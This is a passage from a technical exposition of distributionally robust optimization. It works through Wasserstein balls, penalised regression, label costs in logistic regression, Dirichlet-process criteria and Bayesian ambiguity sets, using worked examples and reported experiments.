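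The largest experiment used the Reuters corpus of 804,414 news documents. Each document belongs to one or more of four categories, and a separate logistic classifier for each category used the presence or absence of 47,236 words. Economics was the rarest category, with about 15% of the documents, and Corporate the most common, with 47%. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained on a tenth of the documents and tested on the other nine-tenths. They reported recall, the share of a category's documents that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of documents it assigns to a category that really belong there. The test results for the two categories were:

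| Training | Economics recall | Economics precision | Corporate recall | Corporate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.6% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| ρ = 1,000 | 70.4% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| ρ = 10,000 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| ρ = 100,000 | 76.8% | 86.6% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| ρ = 1,000,000 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

For every 1,000 Economics documents, the ordinary classifier found 676 and wrongly added about 84 from other categories. With ρ = 100,000 it found 768 and wrongly added about 119, so total mistakes fell. With ρ = 1,000,000 it found 797 but wrongly added about 270, making more mistakes in total than with ordinary training. The common category also improved a little up to ρ = 100,000 and then declined. As with the proteins, the average logistic loss increased in all four categories.

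The improvement had little to do with sampling error. The ordinary classifier's recall for Economics was 67.5% on the training documents and 67.6% on new ones, so there was almost no overfitting to correct. The useful values of ρ were also far larger than the value of about 2 that a confidence interval would call for with this divergence. With about 80,000 training documents and ρ = 100,000, the ball includes distributions that put all the weight on any 29% of the documents. Chance in drawing the sample could not plausibly create so large a difference between the sample and the population. At this size, the method helps by changing the training objective to put more weight on hard cases.

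Simply lowering the classification threshold might achieve part of the same result. An ordinary classifier assigns a document to Economics when the estimated probability exceeds one half. A lower threshold would raise recall and usually reduce precision, as robust training did for this category, but the experiment does not compare the two methods. A similar shift in threshold is less likely to explain the Corporate results, where recall and precision both rose at ρ = 100,000.

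## Wasserstein balls and penalised regression

Reweighting a sample cannot add new cases. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, note that an f-divergence becomes infinite once a distribution gives any probability to a case outside the sample. When measurements vary continuously, a ball of reweightings therefore never contains the true distribution, whatever its radius. A Wasserstein ball avoids this by letting cases move to nearby values. For linear models, the worst-case loss over the ball is the average loss plus a familiar penalty on the size of the coefficients.

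### Moving cases

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The modeller chooses how to measure the distance between two cases. The ball of radius ε contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the sample is at most ε.

Suppose that four pupils had 1, 1, 2 and 3 hours of tutoring and gained 0.5, 3, 2 and 6 marks. Distance is the difference in hours, and the marks stay fixed. At ε = 0.1, the ball contains the distribution in which every pupil's hours change by 0.1, one in which a single pupil's hours change by 0.4, and even one in which a thousandth of one pupil's probability moves by 400 hours. The average distance moved is 0.1 hours in each case.

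### From the worst case to a penalty

A linear model predicts θ·x, the sum of each input times its coefficient, and the absolute loss is |y − θ·x|. If a case's inputs move by Δ, its prediction changes by θ·Δ. The dual norm of θ, written ‖θ‖\*, is the largest change in the prediction that a move of length one can cause. A move of length d therefore changes the prediction by at most d‖θ‖\*, and the absolute loss never changes by more than the prediction does. Since the average distance moved is at most ε, the average loss can rise by at most ε‖θ‖\*.

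The worst case reaches this limit. Move every case by ε in the most damaging direction, which raises the prediction if it is already too high and lowers it if it is too low. Every loss then rises by exactly ε‖θ‖\*, so

worst-case risk = average loss + ε‖θ‖\*.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) proves this result and a version in which the outputs can also move. The penalty is then the dual norm of the longer vector (θ, −1).

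For the four pupils, ordinary training predicts two marks per hour. At ε = 0.1 the worst moves are:

| Hours | Marks gained | Prediction | Loss | Hours after the move | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

The average loss rises from 1.125 to 1.325, an increase of 0.1 × 2. A model that predicts one mark per hour has a higher average loss, 1.375, but half the penalty. This model becomes the robust choice once ε exceeds 0.25, and beyond ε = 1.75 the best coefficient is zero. If the marks can also move, and distance is the straight-line distance in hours and marks, the coefficient starts to fall at ε = 0.28 and reaches 1 at ε = 0.35.

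With several inputs, the penalty depends on how the modeller measures distance. Suppose the coefficients are 3 and 4. Under straight-line distance, the penalty ‖θ‖\* is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If distance is the largest change in any one input, both inputs can move by a full unit at once, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, 7. The lasso, a popular method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, uses this penalty. If distance is the sum of the changes, the worst case puts the whole unit of change on the input with the larger coefficient, and the penalty is 4.

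### Squared errors and class labels

The same argument works for any convex loss with a bounded slope if we multiply the penalty by the steepest slope. It fails for squared error because, if a share p of the probability moves a distance ε/p, the average distance is ε but the average squared error grows without limit as p shrinks.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, solve this by charging for the square of the distance. If the average squared distance is at most ε² and outputs cannot move, then

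worst-case mean squared error = (√(mean squared error) + ε‖θ‖\*)².

The worst-case shift moves each case in proportion to its error. For the pupils, with θ = 2 and ε = 0.1, this raises the mean squared error from 1.81 to 2.39. When distance is measured by the largest change in any input, minimising the worst-case mean squared error gives the square-root lasso, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the root mean squared error. This result requires no assumption about how the data arose, but changing an output must count as an infinite distance.

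Logistic regression has a similar result. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, code the two classes as y = 1 and y = −1 and charge κ for changing a label, on top of the distance between inputs. Let mᵢ = yᵢθ·xᵢ, which is positive when the model classifies case i correctly and large when it does so confidently. If the inputs can take any value, the worst-case log loss is

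minimum over λ ≥ ‖θ‖\* of [average loss + λε + mean of max(0, mᵢ − λκ)].

Changing the label of case i raises its loss by exactly mᵢ and uses κ of the budget, while moving inputs raises the loss by at most ‖θ‖\* per unit of distance. Changing the label therefore raises the loss more per unit of budget when a case is correctly classified and lies further than κ from the boundary between the classes. If κ is infinite, the last term vanishes and the score is the average loss plus ε‖θ‖\*, which is ordinary penalised logistic regression. The support vector machine, a classifier that also penalises correct answers too close to the boundary, has the same form.

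An infinite label cost is a strong assumption. If 20% of the patients in a sample have a complication, then 20% do in every distribution in the ball, so this version does not prepare the model for a hospital where 30% do. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2017) call the assumption counterintuitive because it treats the recorded outputs as certain. They also show that the squared penalty of ridge regression, which can be derived separately as a Bayesian average, is not a worst case over such a ball. For classification with straight-line distance, however, there is a squared penalty for each radius that gives the same model.

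### A penalty on coefficients, not on uneven losses

Gotoh and colleagues show that the worst-case sensitivity of logistic regression equals the norm of the ordinary coefficients when labels cannot change and distance is measured in a straight line. For sets based on reweighting, it was the standard deviation of the losses. This Wasserstein ball therefore gives the same score to two models with equal average loss and equal coefficient norms, even if one makes nearly all its errors on a few cases. It can reduce variability only by shrinking the coefficients.

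Suppose there are 100 training cases, one input with mean 0 and variance 1, and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 2. The ordinary estimate of the coefficient has a standard error of 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the square-root lasso moves the estimate about 0.2 towards zero, or sets it to zero if it was already closer than that. The next table gives the trained model's risk above the best possible value of 4, averaged over training samples, with the standard deviation across samples in brackets.

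| True coefficient | Ordinary training | With a pull of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 (0.057) | 0.006 (0.020) |
| 1 | 0.040 (0.057) | 0.080 (0.098) |

When the input is irrelevant, the penalty removes most of the noise in the estimate. When the true coefficient is large, the penalty makes the estimate too small, which increases the average risk and, as in the complication example, its variability.

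With many inputs, the overall effect depends on how many of them matter. Suppose three of 53 uncorrelated inputs have a coefficient of 1 and the other 50 are irrelevant. The same pull cuts the average excess risk from 2.12 to 0.54 and its standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.22. If all 53 coefficients were 1, the pull would instead double the average excess risk to 4.24 and raise its standard deviation to 0.71.

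### How large should the ball be?

If the ball has to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence and each case has many measurements, its radius shrinks very slowly as cases are added. Fang and colleagues give the standard rate as n^(−1/d) for n cases with d measurements each, when d is above two. With ten measurements, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

Blanchet and colleagues only require the ball to contain some distribution for which the true coefficients are the best choice. In the simplest case, estimating a mean, if the sample mean is 10.3 and the true mean is 10, moving every observation down by 0.3 is enough, even though the moved sample may look quite unlike the true distribution. The gap between a sample mean and the true mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the radius.

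For the square-root lasso with one standardised input and normal noise, their upper bound on the radius at 95% confidence is about 3.25/√n, or 0.33 for 100 cases and 0.16 for 400. The radius also grows with the number of inputs, but only as the square root of that number's logarithm. The bound is conservative. With one input and 100 cases, it would pull the estimate about 0.69 towards zero, so a true coefficient of 1 would be estimated at about 0.31 on average.

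Simulations only partly support the slower shrinkage. In 2017, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained classifiers with 20 inputs on samples of 10 to 1,000 cases and chose the radius ε by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the sample and tests each candidate ε on the rest. They also found the radius with the lowest test error, and the smallest radius whose worst-case loss exceeded the test loss in 95% of trials. All three radii shrank roughly as 1/√n. In a simulation from the 2015 paper, however, the radius needed for 95% confidence was 0.2, 0.02 and 0.003 for samples of 10, 100 and 1,000, which is closer to 1/n.

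### Diabetes patients

Blanchet and colleagues tested the square-root lasso on data from 442 diabetes patients, with 64 predictors made from ten variables and combinations of them. They standardised the variables, trained on 142 randomly chosen patients, tested on the other 300, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives mean squared errors, with the variation across repetitions after the ± sign.

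| Training | Error on training patients | Error on test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 1.38 ± 0.68 |
| Square-root lasso, ε from the formula | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| Square-root lasso, ε from cross-validation | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |

Because the outcome has a variance of 1, predicting the average for every patient would give an error of about 1. Ordinary training did worse than that, and its results depended heavily on which patients it used. The penalty more than halved the average error and reduced the variation by over 90%. Cross-validation gave a slightly lower error than the formula, as expected if the formula's radius is somewhat too large, but the formula requires training only one model.

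Ordinary least squares with 64 predictors and 142 patients is a weak baseline, though. The same researchers also varied the sample size in a simulation with 300 inputs, only three of which mattered. With 350 training cases, the formula reduced the test error from 703 ± 188 to 123 ± 7, of which noise alone accounts for 100. With 10,000 cases, it reduced the error only from 108 ± 3 to 106 ± 1.

### Tumours, radar signals and handwritten digits

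In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression, norm-penalised logistic regression, and the Wasserstein version with a label cost of κ = 1. For the breast cancer and radar data, they trained on a random 60% of the cases and tested on the rest. For handwritten digits, they trained on 1,000 images. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 100 trials. Tail loss is the average log loss over the worst-predicted share of the test cases.

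| Data | Result | Ordinary | Norm penalty | Wasserstein, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Accuracy | 94.4 ± 1.8% | 95.5 ± 1.2% | 95.8 ± 1.2% |
| | Tail loss | 20.3 ± 15.1 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Radar signals | Accuracy | 84.8 ± 4.3% | 86.1 ± 3.1% | 87.0 ± 2.6% |
| | Tail loss | 10.5 ± 6.9 | 4.2 ± 1.5 | 3.5 ± 2.0 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | Accuracy | 93.7 ± 1.1% | 94.6 ± 0.5% | 95.1 ± 0.4% |
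| | Tail loss | 8.7 ± 6.5 | 1.45 ± 0.20 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

Most of the fall in variability comes from having any norm penalty at all. The finite label cost adds a smaller improvement, but on the radar data the tail loss varied more with it. The researchers do not state how they chose ε for this comparison.

In a simulation with ten inputs and 100 training cases, the same researchers found that increasing ε lowered the tail loss but raised the average loss. From about ε = 0.1 upwards, the coefficients were practically zero, so the model gave each class a probability of one half in every case. Its loss was then a constant 0.69, but it was useless as a classifier.

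The 2017 paper tested support vector machines on ten datasets of up to 1,000 cases, using five-fold cross-validation to choose both ε and κ. It split each dataset at random 100 times, with 75% of the cases for training. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Three ways of measuring distance gave 30 comparisons between a finite and an infinite label cost. The finite cost did better in 24, worse in five and equally well in one, so the improvement is less consistent than the paper suggests. On the Australian credit data with straight-line distance, the finite cost raised the score from 92.0 ± 2.2 to 92.3 ± 2.0. Variation across splits changed little on most datasets.

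### A new name for old penalties?

When the label cost is infinite, the robust models are exactly those that penalised regression already produces. A sceptic can therefore argue that the Wasserstein ball only gives the lasso a new justification, and that the diabetes results are evidence for the lasso, whose usefulness was already accepted.

One reply is that the ball gives a reason for choosing a particular norm. Suppose a patient's age is exact but her blood pressure varies from one reading to the next. The modeller can define the ball so that blood pressure can move but age cannot, and the penalty then falls only on the coefficient for blood pressure, whereas an ordinary lasso penalises both. The ball therefore makes the penalty easier to interpret, but the practical value of this depends on knowing something about the errors. In the 2017 comparison, which treated all inputs alike, the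 choice of norm changed the robust classifier's score by less than one point on nine of the ten datasets.

The theory also explains why the penalty should shrink as 1/√n, but this is a weaker reply because the practical advice was not new. Statisticians had already reached nearly the same rule for the square-root lasso by another route. Blanchet and colleagues rightly present the agreement as support for their method.

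The finite label cost is the clearest addition to the familiar penalties, which have no counterpart to it. In 2017, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 images to tell apart three pairs of similar digits. A label cost of κ = 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every radius ε. Accuracy also stayed near its peak over a wider range of ε than with an infinite cost, which makes ε easier to choose. The advantage was smaller for more flexible classifiers. When cross-validation chose the settings, the finite cost raised accuracy on 3s and 8s from 95.2% to 97.0% with polynomial boundaries, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with the more accurate Gaussian kernel, which allows boundaries of almost any shape.

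### Distances shaped by knowledge or by the loss

Fang and colleagues describe knowledge-guided sets from 2025, which build more knowledge into the distance by using existing predictors to shape the cost of moving a case. In a simple version, suppose that an older model has coefficients of 1 and 1, and the modeller forbids moves that would change its predictions. An increase in one input must then come with an equal decrease in the other. For new coefficients of 3 and 4, the straight-line penalty falls from 5 to 0.71, because only the difference between the coefficients now matters. Training therefore pulls the new coefficients towards a multiple of the old ones instead of towards zero. This should help when the old model is roughly right about the relative importance of the inputs, but it adds bias when the old model is wrong about this.

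Fang and colleagues drop the distance between cases. Their set contains the distributions that meet a limit on how widely the cases spread and under which no candidate model's average loss exceeds its average on the sample by more than ε. Under suitable conditions, the required radius shrinks at about 1/√n however many measurements each case has, and the approach extends to outliers and to data that arrive in a dependent sequence. But the definition caps every model's worst-case risk at its average loss on the sample plus ε. The method can therefore differ from ordinary training only where the limits on other models' losses, or on the spread of the cases, keep some models' worst-case risk below that cap.

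The size of the ball remains hard to choose in Wasserstein methods. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a radius with a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution. They compare this with conformal prediction, which sets error limits by ranking past errors. Its correction does not depend on those properties when past and future cases come from the same distribution. Conformal prediction can set these limits too high when there are few large errors to rank, and a well-chosen Wasserstein radius may avoid this.

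## A loss averse to variation across resampled distributions

Reweighting penalises a model's uneven losses, and a Wasserstein ball penalises its coefficients. The smooth criterion from the first section instead penalises a model whose risk differs between plausible distributions, but it needs a probability for each of those distributions. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take these probabilities from a Dirichlet process. They choose the θ that minimises

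V(θ) = average of φ(R_P(θ)) over P, with φ(t) = β exp(t/β) − β,

where P ranges over the distributions that are plausible given the sample. To a close approximation, this adds two things to ordinary training: a pull towards a prior guess about the data, and a penalty on uneven losses that fades as the sample grows.

### Probabilities for whole distributions

A Dirichlet process generates random probability distributions. Its parameters are a prior guess p₀ at the distribution of the data and a number α that expresses confidence in that guess. If we divide all possible cases into groups A₁ to A_k, the probabilities that a generated distribution P assigns to these groups follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αp₀(A₁) to αp₀(A_k). For any single group A, P(A) therefore has mean p₀(A) and variance p₀(A)(1 − p₀(A))/(α + 1), so a larger α keeps P closer to the guess.

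After n observed cases, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet process. Its confidence is α + n, and its centre is

P̄ = [α/(α + n)] p₀ + [n/(α + n)] P̂ₙ,

so the guess counts for as much as α real cases. Suppose the guess gives every patient an even chance of a complication, α is 2, and 4 of 20 patients have one. The centre then puts the complication rate at 5/22, or 22.7%, and the rate varies among plausible distributions with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. With 40 complications among 200 patients, the centre is 20.3% and the standard deviation 2.8 points.

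Bayesian statisticians usually place a prior on the parameters of a model. Bariletto and Ho instead place it on the data distribution and treat θ as a quantity to choose, so θ does not have to belong to a probability model and could be the weights of a neural network.

If α is zero, every plausible distribution is a random reweighting of the sample, as in the Bayesian bootstrap. Bariletto and Ho advise against setting α to zero because a finite sample gives only partial information about which cases can occur. A positive α lets the plausible distributions include cases that the sample lacks, which the reweighting methods could not do. But these cases come from p₀, so they are only as realistic as that guess.

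### Ridge regression as the neutral case

Without aversion, the score is the plain average of the risks, which equals the risk under the centre P̄:

[n/(α + n)] × average loss on the sample + [α/(α + n)] × risk under p₀.

Take a linear model with squared loss, and let p₀ make the output and all the inputs independent standard normal variables. Under p₀ the error y − θ·x is then normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients, so the risk under p₀ is 1 + ‖θ‖². Multiplying the score by (α + n)/n and dropping the constant leaves

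mean squared error on the sample + (α/n) ‖θ‖²,

which is exactly ridge regression with penalty α/n. The penalty arises because inputs and output are unrelated in the imagined data, where any coefficient other than zero only adds error. With a single input whose squares average 1, the method multiplies the ordinary estimate by n/(n + α). For α = 5, the factor is 0.95 with 100 cases and 0.67 with ten.

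The rule in the first section that multiplied the mean of five cases by five-sixths is another instance, with α = 1 and a guess centred on zero. Here too, the pull toward the guess helps only if the guess is close enough to the truth. The risk under p₀ does not change with the sample, so it makes the score vary less, but a poor guess biases the score.

Bariletto and Ho obtain the lasso in a similar way, by giving input j a variance of 1/|θⱼ| under p₀. This choice is less convincing as a prior belief, because the guess about the data depends on the model being evaluated.

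### What the aversion adds

V(θ) ranks models the same way as the smooth score, β log(mean of exp(R_P/β)). As the first section explained, this score is equivalent to a worst case over the probabilities of the distributions, with a penalty of β times the relative entropy for moving them away from their starting values, here the posterior. As β grows without limit, the score approaches the neutral one, which is ridge regression in the example above, and as β approaches zero, it approaches a plain worst case.

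A Dirichlet process posterior does not rule out any distribution over the cases that p₀ or the sample allows, even one that puts almost all its probability on a single case. In the limit, the score is therefore the highest loss that any possible case could produce, and the sample hardly matters. If α is zero, the score is the highest loss on any training case.

Between the limits, a second-order expansion shows what the aversion penalises:

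smooth score ≈ mean of R_P + Var(R_P)/(2β).

The first term is the neutral score. To find the variance, suppose that group i has a share pᵢ under P̄ and a loss ℓᵢ. In a Dirichlet process with confidence α + n, the random share of group i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(α + n + 1), and the shares of groups i and j have covariance −pᵢpⱼ/(α + n + 1). The risk is the sum of shares times losses, so adding up these terms gives

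Var(R_P) = V̄/(α + n + 1),

where V̄ is the variance of the loss from case to case under P̄. Hence

smooth score ≈ risk under P̄ + V̄/(2β(α + n + 1)).

Aversion to variation across distributions therefore becomes a penalty on spread across cases. This penalty has the same form as the one from relative-entropy reweighting, with δ = 1/(β(α + n + 1)). The aversion does not directly penalise variability across training samples, so if the method reduces that variability, the prior guess is the more obvious reason.

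Consider again the model with a loss of 0.1 on nine cases and 2.0 on a tenth, whose average loss is 0.29, and its rival with a loss of 0.35 on every case. Set α to zero so that only the sample matters. The rival scores 0.35 throughout. The first model's exact smooth scores, for the original ten cases and for a sample of 100 with the same proportions, are:

| Training cases | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
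| 10 | 0.306 | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.292 | 0.298 |

At β = 0.2, the even model scores better with ten cases but worse with 100. The larger sample makes it much less plausible that high losses occur in far more than one case in ten, so the penalty is smaller. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n penalty from a chi-square ball with radius ρ/n. By the theorem of Gotoh and colleagues, with the matching δ, the variance of the loss then falls by an amount of order 1/n, while the average risk changes only by order 1/n².

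The prior guess p₀ also contributes to V̄. When p₀ is standard normal, the squared loss on cases drawn from it has variance 2(1 + ‖θ‖²)², which grows quickly as the coefficients get larger. So in regression, aversion to variation strengthens ridge regression's shrinkage of the coefficients towards zero.

### Training by resampling

Nobody can compute the average over all plausible distributions exactly, so Bariletto and Ho approximate it with M random distributions of T cases each. Their recommended version, the Multinomial-Dirichlet approximation, works as follows:

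1. Draw T cases. Each comes from p₀ with probability α/(α + n), and is otherwise a randomly chosen training case.
2. Draw T numbers from a gamma distribution with shape (α + n)/T, and divide each by their sum to get the weights of the cases.
3. Repeat the first two steps M times, then keep all the cases and weights fixed.
4. For any θ, calculate the weighted average loss Hᵢ in each random distribution i, and average φ(Hᵢ) over the M distributions.

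The gradient of the result is the average over i of

exp(Hᵢ/β) × (weighted average gradient of the loss in distribution i).

Training can therefore use ordinary stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm picks one of the M distributions and moves θ to reduce the risk under that distribution, taking a longer step if the risk is high. At β = 0.2, a distribution with a risk of 0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a risk of 0.3. Bariletto and Ho describe this as a soft worst case. If the loss is convex in θ, the whole score is also convex in θ.

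The loss gives extra weight to whole distributions, so a hard case gains influence only through the distributions in which it is common. For the ten cases above, the bad case's share of the total weight rises from 0.10 to 0.26 at β = 0.2. With 100 cases, ten of them bad, the bad cases' combined share rises only to 0.11. Outliers gain weight in the same way, so Bariletto and colleagues later added a filter for poorly fitting cases.

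The choice of T affects more than accuracy. With T cases per distribution, the variance of the risk is not V̄/(α + n + 1) but

V̄ × (α + n + T)/(T(α + n + 1)).

For 100 training cases, T = 50 and a small α, this is three times the exact value. As n grows with T fixed, it approaches V̄/T instead of zero, so the penalty no longer vanishes. Bariletto and colleagues recommend a relatively small T for large datasets, to limit the computation in each step, and more random distributions to compensate. More distributions make the average more precise, but they do not remove this excess variance.

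The scale of the loss also matters, because β is in the same units. In their simulations, Bariletto and Ho multiply the loss by 0.001 for numerical stability and set β to 1, which is equivalent to β = 1,000 for the original loss. Two distributions with risks of 1 and 2 then differ in weight by only 0.1%. With 100 cases and T = 50, the aversion penalty is about V̄/67,000. A penalty this small can hardly change the trained model unless the losses are in the hundreds. A large difference between averse and neutral training in these simulations would need another explanation, such as the random draws or the search, which starts with all coefficients at zero and leaves them small if it stops early.

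### What the guarantees cover

The theorems of Bariletto and Ho assume that every loss lies between 0 and some maximum B. They then bound the largest difference, over all models, between V(θ) and φ of the true risk. The bound is the steepest slope of φ times the sum of three terms:

- n/(α + n) times the largest gap between any model's average loss on the sample and its true risk
- α/(α + n) times B
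- B²/(2β)

Standard learning theory shows that the first term shrinks with n if the class of models is not too flexible. The second also shrinks, and one can replace its B with the largest error in the risks under p₀, so a good guess tightens the bound. The third does not depend on n, so in the convergence theorem β grows without limit as data accumulate, and the trained model's risk approaches the lowest possible risk.

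The third term is very loose. With losses between 0 and 1 and β = 1, it equals 0.5 for any sample size, so the bound exceeds the largest error any model could make. The proof replaces the squared difference between two risks with its maximum, B², but by the variance formula, the posterior variance of a risk is at most B²/(4(α + n + 1)), or about 0.0025 for 100 cases. Aversion therefore fades as n grows even if β stays constant, so convergence does not require β to grow.

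The ridge example violates the assumption of bounded losses, because squared errors on normally distributed cases have no maximum. Some plausible distributions also put nearly all their probability on one imagined case, so the exact V(θ) is infinite whenever β is below 2(1 + ‖θ‖²). At β = 1, this includes every model. Multiplying the loss by 0.001 keeps the exact V(θ) finite at β = 1 for any model with ‖θ‖² below 499. The approximation is always finite because it uses finitely many cases.

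None of these results establishes that performance is steadier than with ordinary training. One of them shows that, as the sample grows, the trained parameters have the same limiting distribution as those from ordinary training if α shrinks to zero and β grows suitably. Any reduction in variability across training samples would therefore have to come from small or moderate samples, where only experiments can measure it.

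A different approximation, stick-breaking, also has a guarantee. It splits a total probability of one into successively smaller random pieces, and its error bound contains the factor ((α + n)/(α + n + 1))ᵀ, where n is the number of cases and T is the number of pieces. For 100 cases, that factor is still 0.61 with 50 pieces, and it takes about 460 pieces to bring it below 0.01.

### Ambiguity sets built from a posterior

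A Dirichlet process assumes almost nothing about the shape of the data distribution. A shop that believes demand follows an exponential distribution can do more with a small sample by placing a posterior on that distribution's one parameter, but it then has to worry that the exponential shape is wrong. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take the worst case over a relative-entropy ball of radius ε around the model for each parameter value, and average these worst cases over the posterior. For small ε the score is approximately

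the posterior average of (m + s√(2ε)),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the loss under a given parameter value.

This almost reverses what Bariletto and Ho do. The ball protects against a wrong shape, but the plain average over parameter values adds no penalty for uncertainty about which value is right. Two decisions with the same average m and the same average s get the same score, even if the risk of one depends far more on the unknown parameter. If ε is fixed, the penalty also remains however much data the shop collects.

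In *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) object that an average of worst cases is not a worst case, so no single distribution explains the resulting decision. They propose two sets of distributions that each have a worst case. One is a relative-entropy ball around the posterior's average distribution. The other contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the model, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε.

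Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, consider the second set for normal data with known variance σ² and an unknown mean whose posterior variance is σₙ². The set is then a ball of radius ε − σₙ²/(2σ²) around the normal distribution with the posterior mean. With a nearly flat prior, σₙ² is σ²/n, so for 20 cases the set is empty unless ε is at least 0.025. If the normal model is correct, the ε needed to include the true distribution averages about 1/n, or 0.05 here. If ε stays fixed as n grows, the subtracted term shrinks and the ball gets slightly larger, so the modeller has to reduce ε to become less cautious with more data.

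Dellaporta and colleagues compared their sets with the method of Shapiro and colleagues on an inventory problem in which each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. They used 20 training observations and repeated the experiment 500 times. All the methods approximate their scores with simulated demand. With five products, normal demand and a correct model, both new sets gave a lower mean cost and a lower variance. With a single product, they did so only for some settings, and mostly with 25 or 100 simulated values. With 900, the methods performed about equally well, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from needing fewer simulations. The variance in these comparisons combines spread across cases with variability across training samples.

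On weekly returns of 28 American stocks, the set based on average relative entropy gave about the same trade-off between mean and variance as the older method, but took about a hundredth of a second to solve instead of several seconds. The ball around the posterior's average distribution did worse than both.

All these sets depend on the parametric model. In *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025), the same researchers fit a normal distribution to data with 20% outliers. The outliers shift the posterior so that its average distribution is closer to a wrong distribution with too high a mean (relative entropy 0.18) than to the true one (0.38). Any ball around that average large enough to include the true distribution also includes the wrong one. To correct this, they draw data distributions from the Dirichlet process, fit the parametric model to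 each with a measure of distance that outliers affect less, and centre the set on the average of the fitted models. In the example, this centre is closer to the true distribution than to the wrong one.

*A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) divides the uncertainty differently. It uses a posterior for the means and covariances and an ambiguity set for the rest of the distribution's shape.

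Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure how fast a decision's expected cost rises when either the posterior or the model of the data is slightly wrong. Sensitivity to errors in the posterior vanishes as the posterior variance shrinks to zero, but sensitivity to errors in the model remains even after the parameters are learned. By the same reasoning, the Dirichlet process criterion offers little protection against distribution shift once the sample is large, because its posterior concentrates around the distribution that produced the training data.

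The smooth criterion is also tied to average loss, whereas a bank may care about expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. Suppose a loan is known to lose 1 unit in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise, so its expected shortfall is 1. A second loan has either a 0% or a 10% chance of losing 1 unit, with equal probability. Its expected shortfall is therefore 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, so the loan with unknown odds looks safer. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove that such averages move in the wrong direction as beliefs become more dispersed. They instead use the posterior to construct an ambiguity set and take the worst expected shortfall over that set. A separate aversion parameter determines the set's size, and under suitable conditions the set shrinks as the posterior concentrates.

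### Several related sources of data

Data often come from several sources, such as hospitals or age groups, that are similar but not identical. Training one model on all of them ignores the differences, while training a separate model for each wastes information. Bariletto and colleagues handle this with a hierarchical Dirichlet process. Each source's data distribution comes from a Dirichlet process with confidence α_s, centred on a shared distribution. The shared distribution is also unknown and comes from a Dirichlet process with confidence α₀, centred on a prior guess.

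Let source s have n_s of the N cases in total. Without aversion, the score of a model for that source is a weighted average of three quantities:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average loss on the source's own cases | n_s/(α_s + n_s) |
| Average loss on the cases from all sources | α_s/(α_s + n_s) × N/(α₀ + N) |
| Risk under the prior guess | α_s/(α_s + n_s) × α₀/(α₀ + N) |

Suppose a hospital has 50 of 1,000 patients, with α_s = 50 and α₀ = 10. Half of the weight goes to its own patients, 49.5% to all patients and 0.5% to the guess, so each of its own patients counts about 21 times as much as a patient from elsewhere. If the hospital had 5,000 patients, about 99% of the weight would go to them directly. Using a very large α_s amounts to pooling all the data, while using a very large α₀ amounts to training each source separately. With squared loss and a standard normal guess, the method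 becomes ridge regression with an additional term for the squared errors on the pooled data.

To include aversion, the algorithm first draws a shared distribution given all the data, then draws the source's distribution given the shared one and the source's own cases. It applies φ to the resulting risks as before. The guarantees also hold for each source as its own sample grows, and the bound is tighter if the other sources resemble it. Bariletto and colleagues choose α_s and α₀ by cross-validation and report that the method generally did better than both pooled and separate training.

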